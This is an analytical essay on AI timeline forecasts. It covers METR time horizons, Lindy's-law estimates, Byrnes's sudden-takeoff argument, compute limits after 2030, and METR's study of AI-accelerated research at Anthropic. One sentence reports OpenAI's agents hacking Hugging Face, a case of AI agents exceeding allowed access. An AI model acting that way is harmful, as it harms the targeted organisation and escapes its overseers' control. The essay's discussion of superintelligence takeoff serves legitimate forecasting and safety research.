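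Exponential growth has to end eventually, possibly because of limits on chips and computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* warns against assuming that it will end soon. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in some countries were about to level off, and the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

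### When growth is faster than exponential

The doublings might also get faster. Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that an AI able to notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working on a task of almost any length. Beyond some point, each doubling of the horizon should then be easier than the last.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and one unrepaired mistake ruins the task. It then has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without ruining the task. If it repairs half its mistakes, that rises to about 138 steps, and if it repairs 90% of them, to about 690. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 95% doubles the number of steps, and raising it from 95% to 97.5% doubles it again, so each doubling takes a smaller improvement than the last. An agent that repaired every mistake would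 have no limit on the number of steps.

If the first doubling in the worked example takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-month horizon arrives after 1.6 years instead of 2.0. All later doublings, however many, happen within 3.6 years of the start. Real systems would reach some other limit first, but the example shows how wrong a forecast can be if it assumes a constant doubling time when the doublings are speeding up.

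Greenblatt thinks this has already happened for software tasks that are cheap to check and need no new ideas. An AI can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting the program until it passes. He estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be only four times as long. In his own trials, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two large software projects, but made at most a little over a week of progress on a difficult AI research task.

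Results on METR's tasks give mixed evidence about the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which predicted a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against the curve, and Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. But the METR chart that Naam reproduces shows Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve. METR changed its tasks in between, so some of the jump may come from that change.

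### Success on real work inside AI companies

In November 2026, Naam mainly argued that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses records published by OpenAI and Google of how often AI completes their researchers' own tasks. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predicted.

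Part of the gap exists because METR times skilled people who are new to a codebase. Someone who works on it every day might finish in a tenth of the time. Naam accepts this, but says a factor of ten is not enough to explain the whole gap. Even if the full factor applied, gaps of about three and four times would remain. That is close to the factor of two or three that Redwood Research's Greenblatt estimated in March for tasks inside AI companies. Greenblatt did not think that gap was growing quickly.

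If the gap stays the same size, it only delays the arrival date. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months to close at one doubling every four months. If the internal horizon doubled only every 18 months, closing the same gap would take more than seven years. Naam's evidence on growth therefore matters more than his evidence on the present level. The growth evidence comes only from OpenAI, because Google has published figures for only one period.

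OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. The results in the lower half of this table come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, treating each range as a single task length at its geometric midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
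| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

On this rough calculation, Naam is right about reliable work, but at 50% success OpenAI's internal horizon has grown almost as fast as the benchmark horizon. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

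The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A company that wants to replace its researchers with AI needs the AI to be reliable, because people have to spend time finding and fixing each failure. An attacker who can repeatedly try to break into a computer system may need the AI to succeed only occasionally.

The dispute has spread beyond Naam's essays. One critic of the commentator Richard Hanania argued that METR's horizon, the Epoch index and other measures all show rapid exponential growth, and that extending them implies very short timelines. Hanania answered with one of Naam's charts in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. OpenAI's data suggest that a single trend line would be misleading. The company's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code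 to run finished models.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

A tidy task has a clear goal, comes with everything needed to do it, and has an answer that a computer can check. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of how its original tasks differ from real work: a program scores every answer, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the people whose times set the chart's scale were few and unrepresentative, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace human workers. That goes too far, given that programmers now delegate substantial projects to AI, but his objection applies to forecasts for work unlike METR's tasks.

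Since reinforcement learning works best on well-defined tasks, progress on messy work may be slower. Newsroom America reports that one of METR's new tests in November required models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Greenblatt thinks judgment comes mostly from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and that this stage improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If the threshold in the worked example depended on judgment and the doubling time were two to three times 131 days, AI would reach the threshold in four to six years instead of two.

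New ideas can be a bottleneck even where a computer can check the result. In July 2026, METR compared how much people and AI agents had to spend to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People needed about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Of six models with budgets of up to $10,000, the two best achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older ones made no real progress. Agents were competitive at small budgets but fell behind people as spending grew.

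Running a business is messier still. Wiblin describes trials in which AI managers ran a real shop and café, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. He concludes that AI still struggles to run a business, and counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. He recorded this in July, but the problem has persisted through several new models. In late November, thezvi found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems yet often failed to work out what the user wanted.

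In his essay for Second Thoughts, Steve Newman imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every sport, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with teammates. People similarly judge AI by the tasks that are easy to test, and may not discover what else it lacks until it attempts harder-to-test ones. A reader replied that many of Newman's examples, such as running a classroom or helping a struggling team, are hard for AI mainly because nobody has given it the necessary information and authority.

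Under the threshold formula, a large gap between current and dangerous AI doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. If dangerous AI needed a horizon a thousand times as long as GPT-5's, it would arrive after about ten doublings, or 3.6 years after GPT-5 at the middle rate. If it needs an ability that doesn't improve along with the horizon, as Newman suspects, the formula doesn't give a date.

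## Whether the need for a new method would leave more time

Many researchers believe that AI lacks such an ability and that companies will never produce it by scaling language models. AGI would then require a new method. On this view, a run of incremental models is good news because no one has found that method yet.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, explains the idea in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) by comparing it to reaching the moon. Builders can make ever taller towers, then switch to a hot air balloon that rises much higher, but neither will ever get there. Steven Byrnes uses the example of chess engines in a June 2026 note to his essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). Each new version of the program Stockfish easily beats the last, yet no chess engine is going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at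 some things and stay bad at others that matter more, so steady gains on benchmarks don't refute the claim that a new method is needed.

### What language models might lack

Sceptics disagree about what is missing. According to Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model. Gary Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else.

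The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main thing AI models lack is continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. Patel (2025) had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and his main complaint was that they didn't improve over time as a person would. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't remember last week's corrections as a new employee would, and it begins each job with only the notes someone gives it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that companies were training models on one checkable skill after another, and that this approach would have no future if they were close to a system that learned like a person.

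Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher, was more concerned with whether AI agents could do a job. In October 2025, in remarks quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he compared an agent to an employee or intern and said that agents could not yet do such work, but that he expected them to in about a decade. The following month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

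These doubts were common among researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the coding agents of late 2025 appeared, and it was unclear from the question how much training techniques could change and still count as current approaches.

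Karpathy changed his mind about agents within two months. Wiblin quotes him saying that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and describing the new agents as a powerful alien tool. But Karpathy was talking about programming and did not give a new date for AGI. In December 2025 Patel, a prominent sceptic, still objected that models lacked the abilities they needed to be useful across the economy. But even he did not predict a long wait, since in the same essay he expected AGI within a decade or two.

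### If language models are enough

If scaling and reinforcement learning can produce dangerous AI by themselves, we can't infer how much time is left from the lack of a new paradigm. The coding agents of late 2025 are the best evidence that known methods can overcome a supposed barrier. In October, most people found agents too unreliable to use. By December, tens of thousands of programmers were giving Claude Opus 4.5 substantial projects to do alone. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Companies had used more data and computing power, and the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step.

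Since one mistake can ruin a long task, small improvements in reliability can have a large effect. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will finish it 90% of the time. Somewhere in that range, delegating the task becomes quicker than doing it yourself. Users then notice a sudden change, even though the method is the same and the error rate fell smoothly.

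Sceptics have misjudged such limits before. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this the next year.

The success of coding agents doesn't prove that language models can reach AGI, since programming suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Wiblin still thinks current methods may be unable to produce some abilities, including learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations and original research insight. He also says that nobody outside the companies knows how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on other kinds of task.

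The sceptics' claim is also mainly about AGI, and some dangerous capabilities require much less than AGI. Language models were enough for OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, shortly after Wiblin recorded his episode.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long we would wait for AGI if the sceptics are right that it needs a new paradigm. By this law, the longer it has been since the last such advance, the longer we should expect to wait for the next.

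Let *a* be the number of years since the last advance and W the further wait until the next. If there is nothing special about the present moment, the share of the gap that has already passed, a/(a + W), is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t exactly when that share is less than a/(a + t), so

P(W > t) = a / (a + t)

The median wait is the value of t at which the formula equals one half, which is t = a. The chance that the advance has come reaches 25% when the formula equals three quarters, at t = a/3. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so he gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance that large within a little over five years.

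Alexander points out that people who think language models are enough also expect AGI to take about three to five years. Someone who agrees completely with LeCun could therefore still have to take seriously the possibility of AGI in the next few years.

By the same formula, another year without a new paradigm raises *a* from 9 to 10 and the median wait from nine years to ten. Since a year has also passed, the median date moves two years later. The hopeful argument holds here, because the time left has grown. But the chance of an advance within the next three years falls only from 25% to 23%.

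The formula's result depends heavily on which past advance the missing one is supposed to match. This table applies the formula to four entries in Alexander's list of landmarks, counting from 2026.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
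| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

People also choose these landmarks in hindsight, so someone may already have published the method that later researchers will call the next paradigm. Or there may be no single event to wait for. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the past improvement in algorithms' efficiency to many small changes, and only a minor part to breakthroughs like the transformer.

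The shape of the distribution makes only a modest difference unless breakthroughs come at fairly regular intervals. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same every year and the median wait were still nine years, the 25% point would be 3.7 years away instead of three. If the wait followed a bell curve centred on nine years with a standard deviation of three, the 25% point would be seven years away.

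A bigger weakness is the assumption that AGI needs only one more advance. Suppose it needs two, one after the other, and each has a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median wait of nine years. The time by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving then rises from 3.7 years to 12.5. Anyone who agrees with Steve Newman that AI needs several more breakthroughs can accept Lindy's law and still expect a long wait.

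Alexander himself thinks the formula overestimates the wait. As a field matures, discoveries get harder but more people look for them, and he thinks these effects usually keep the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to it. His argument depends on the number of researchers continuing to grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.

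A new method would also take time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that companies spent most of those years scaling up, and that they now have the data centres to train a promising new method at full size almost immediately. The development of reasoning models partly supports his view, since little more than a year passed between OpenAI's first release and the coding agents of late 2025. A delay of one to five years would move his 25% date from 2029 to between 2030 and 2034.

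Slow progress in language models could bring a new paradigm closer. Alexander expects companies to avoid risky alternatives while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, then continue from where language models left off. A disappointing year might therefore make AGI less likely to come from language models while drawing more money and talent to whatever replaces them.

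### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that the new kind of AI that replaces them could reach it with almost no warning. He guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but he thinks the new kind of AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run.

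Byrnes points out that the human brain has one basic design, which evolved for life on the savannah but turned out to be capable of farming, science and building rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, located mainly in the cortex, that nobody has yet discovered and that language models don't have. He argues that language models get most of their power by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know.

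Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero started from nothing, but once it reached the level of a skilled human, it needed little extra work to go far beyond it. A brain-like AI would similarly look unimpressive beside language models until its designers had solved nearly every important problem. Byrnes estimates that the remaining research would then take 0 to 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027* envisages millions for the same gap.

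Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, and that with enough parallel hardware the training might take a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, and a superintelligence might exist before anyone had released a weaker version to the public. A leading group that kept its methods secret could slow down on purpose, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

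If he is right, measuring language models can teach us almost nothing about when dangerous AI will arrive. It could be twenty years away and still come with almost no warning. Safety researchers would have to prepare for the new paradigm while it still looked unimpressive.

### Whether a new method would arrive gradually

Critics who discussed the essay with Byrnes replied that a poor version of the new method would come first. Its inventors probably wouldn't find the most efficient algorithm at first, and companies with huge data centres could make up for the inefficiency. One critic expected someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, in which case its first visible effect would be to speed up existing trends.

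The same critic disputed the AlphaZero comparison. He estimated that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which is a lot if computing power is scarce. He also argued that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. Someone could explain the essentials of a modern language model in about thirty pages, yet building one took years of research. Another critic added that evolution works by small steps, so the parts of the brain's algorithm must have been useful individually.

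Byrnes answers that the early versions would be worse than language models, so they would attract little attention. He doubts that adding imitation would help, since a person who automatically copied what others said would probably understand less. A third commenter compares the problem to copying a steam engine piece by piece. Inventors developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a copy may not run until the last piece is in place.

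The record of AI so far favours the critics. The transformer took years to scale, and reasoning models sped up the existing trend without replacing it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make people very rich. The exceptions he offers, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, are weak parallels for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. His estimate is also hard for others to check, because he keeps some of his technical reasons private on the grounds that publishing them might help someone build the system. Still, he predicts that no impressive brain-like systems will appear until just before dangerous AI arrives, so their absence is little evidence against him.

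Even if the critics are right, there would not be much more time. The critic who replied at greatest length expected takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of about a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years. The bigger practical difference is that people would see a gradual takeoff in the measurements they already follow.

### Growth in computing power after 2030

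Progress may slow around 2030 because of limits on computing power, regardless of any need for new ideas. AI companies have increased their computing power partly by taking a growing share of the world's chips and memory from phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge fraction of all production by 2030. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as manufacturers expand production and improve the chips. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, while the computing power available for AI has been tripling.

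Figures from Genewein and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies invest 2.5 times as much in them, and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows about 11-fold. If investment could grow only 20% a year, effective computing power would grow 5.4-fold (1.5 × 1.2 × 3). If every tenfold increase in effective computing power brings the same gain in capability, progress would then continue at about 70% of its former speed. If algorithms also improved only twofold a year, because researchers had fewer chips for experiments, progress would slow to about half its former speed.

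A forecaster who expects this slowdown should give a higher yearly chance of arrival through 2030 than afterward. Suppose she gives a 10% chance for each year from 2027 to 2030 and 5% for each later year. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 34%, the same as if she expected no slowdown and gave 10% for every year, but her median arrival year is 2036 instead of 2033.

Short forecasts are therefore less stable than they look. At the start of 2027, the forecaster's median for AGI is 9.3 years away. If AGI has not arrived four years later, at the end of 2030, her median is then 13.5 years away. She would lengthen her forecast because AI had failed to reach the milestone before growth slowed. A merely incremental model in 2026 would be much weaker evidence for doing so.

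The date of the slowdown is uncertain. Wiblin reports that the rent for a 2022 Nvidia chip had risen 50% in about six months, and high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. Genewein and colleagues think the current pace could continue until at least the end of the decade, but consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then.

The slowdown would also delay some kinds of AI more than others, and would matter most if AGI comes from ever larger language models. A new paradigm of the kind Alexander describes could use the data centres that companies had already built, and the brain-like AI that Byrnes fears would hardly need them.

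## How AI-assisted research shortens the time that remains

A shortage of chips would slow AI progress, but AI systems that help with AI research would speed it up. Researchers at an AI company come up with an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment on the company's chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. Language models first took over some of the coding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. One researcher said that with AI's help, they now try far more.

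More experiments turn up more improvements, which go into the next model. That model can do more of the coding and perhaps some of the planning, so the model after it arrives sooner. If the cycle keeps speeding up, a forecaster who extrapolates from the old pace will predict that dangerous AI arrives later than it does.

In an invented example, a milestone is four years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and it then stays constant, the milestone is two years away. Now suppose the pace starts at double and doubles again each year. After T years the company has made

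progress = 2 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

measured in years at the old pace. Setting this equal to 4 gives T = log₂(1 + 2 ln 2), which is 1.25 years, or 15 months.

| Distance, in years at the old pace | Time at a constant doubled pace | Time if the pace also doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 years | 15 months |
| 8 | 4 years | 23 months |
| 16 | 8 years | 33 months |

In the last column, four times the distance takes only a little over twice as long. Two forecasters who put dangerous AI 4 and 16 years away at the old pace would disagree by only a year and a half about when it arrives. Steve Newman's wide ocean is therefore much less reassuring if AI progress keeps accelerating.

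The acceleration may not be visible in individual releases, because if a company makes progress twice as fast and also releases models twice as often, each model improves on the last by as much as before.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Doubling the speed at which researchers work doesn't double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. A simple model gives labour L and computing power C equal weight:

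pace ∝ √(L × C)

Making research 1.7 times as fast with the same computing power requires 1.7², or about 2.9, times as much labour. Making the staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up research by only 30%.

The amount of code researchers write is an even less direct measure of the pace of progress. In July, METR (2026) published a calculation by Thomas Kwa that starts from an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that each line was still as valuable as before. The simplest formula then makes researchers 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive, and his alternatives give 2.3 to 2.9. Under the equal-weight model, these gains would make overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

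Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on his post gave a reason for doubt, saying that AI made it quicker to test product ideas but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger gain in labour. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Her argument has three steps:

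1. AI capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If better algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.
2. If labour and computing power for experiments count equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
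3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, she estimates that they need about 10 times the labour.

The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues give for chips, investment and algorithms support her first step. By their figures, better algorithms provide about 45% of the yearly growth, so algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double total growth if chips and investment kept growing at their current rates.

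Cotra points out that her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that in informal polls in October, staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the equal-weight model applied directly, 12 times the labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast, well above METR's best estimate. Either the staff overrate the help they get, or much of that help goes into finding harder ideas.

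There is good reason to suspect that people overestimate how much AI improves their productivity. In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated such gains. When Anthropic published a fourfold productivity estimate for an earlier model, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what employees had been asked and how long they had spent answering.

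### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November report on Anthropic, cited earlier as evidence of recursive self-improvement, measures the pace of progress directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but did not test the unreleased models.

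METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. In the invented example, if the pace stayed constant, the milestone would be 3.1 years away with a 1.3-times speedup and 16 months away with a 3-times speedup. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements about the estimate.

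The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model from when most of Anthropic's employees got access, which let it include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

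The interval makes the result look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

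Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and thought that AECI had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise unchanged growth. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. If so, people who followed every release could reasonably have called the year's progress incremental while progress inside Anthropic was accelerating.

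### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR roughly guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the cause. As Rodriguez describes the reasoning, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

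METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. An earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models.

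For now, AI mostly assists people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". But AI can speed up researchers' work without replacing them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

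Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because of the redactions. Anthropic was allowed to remove anything non-public, and it removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. The Indian Express reports that some safety researchers and commentators found it contradictory for Anthropic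 to advocate caution while accelerating towards a threshold that many consider dangerous.

METR disclosed several limits on its independence. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. These limits don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they mean readers have to rely on METR's reputation for much of the assurance that published data would normally provide.

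### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had given lower figures a few months earlier. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

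Anthropic gave the next two figures in documents published with its new models. In September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. It gave 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because METR included newer, unreleased models.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. An estimate of at least 1.5 allows for 2, and 1.7 is well inside METR's interval. The dispute is mainly about the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable models require stronger safeguards. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

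Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but Anthropic said in its IPO filing only that it "may imminently meet" it. The answer could depend on the choice of baseline. METR compares the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was unusually slow in that period, double its rate might still be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR as finding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

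### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. This is close to the 1.74 that follows from METR's two main figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8. The group calculated that the speedup from AI had reached this level five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

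The figure surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. Research taste, in the first row below, means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

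| Method | What it does | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour productivity | Extends staff's own estimates exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Assumes each further ECI point speeds up software research by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
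| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes better software alone can sustain an explosion in capability | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the group allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. In the fourth row, the earlier date assumes that AI provided no meaningful automation a year ago and that the whole speed-up has come since, while the later date assumes the staff's estimates are accurate.

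Several of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The filtered model includes it and gives the earliest date. When the group also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the model's dates moved later, because the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most simulations that matched only the November figure.

All of the forecasters who took part now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and most of these dates fit that forecast. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. An arrival in 2027 would be at most 14 months after the post.

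The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent forecasts would be. Several of the methods rely on the same data from Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the group's overall view. The group also published quickly, without having worked out why its earlier model was wrong. It warned that its modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

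Under Bayes' rule, how much a forecaster should update on a report from METR depends heavily on how much they trust its measurement. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and thinks METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if the speed-up were that large. If METR would also report a doubling in 10% of cases where the speed-up was smaller, the forecaster's probability should rise to 23%. If that false-positive rate were only 2%, it should rise to 59%. The filtered model omits this step because it treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as known. However, the 4% came from a model, and a forecaster who already doubted that model would have started with a higher probability.

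### When experiments become the bottleneck

The main objection to these forecasts is that faster researchers will soon be waiting for their experiments to run. An AI can write a hundred training programs in an afternoon, but the company may only have enough chips to run ten of them.

Under the equal-weight model, more labour always helps, although with diminishing returns. Under a stricter model, some of the work cannot speed up at all. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes 40% of the time a research project needs, that the other 60% is labour, and that AI makes the labour k times as fast. The pace then rises to

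1 / (0.4 + 0.6/k)

times its old value, which can never exceed 2.5.

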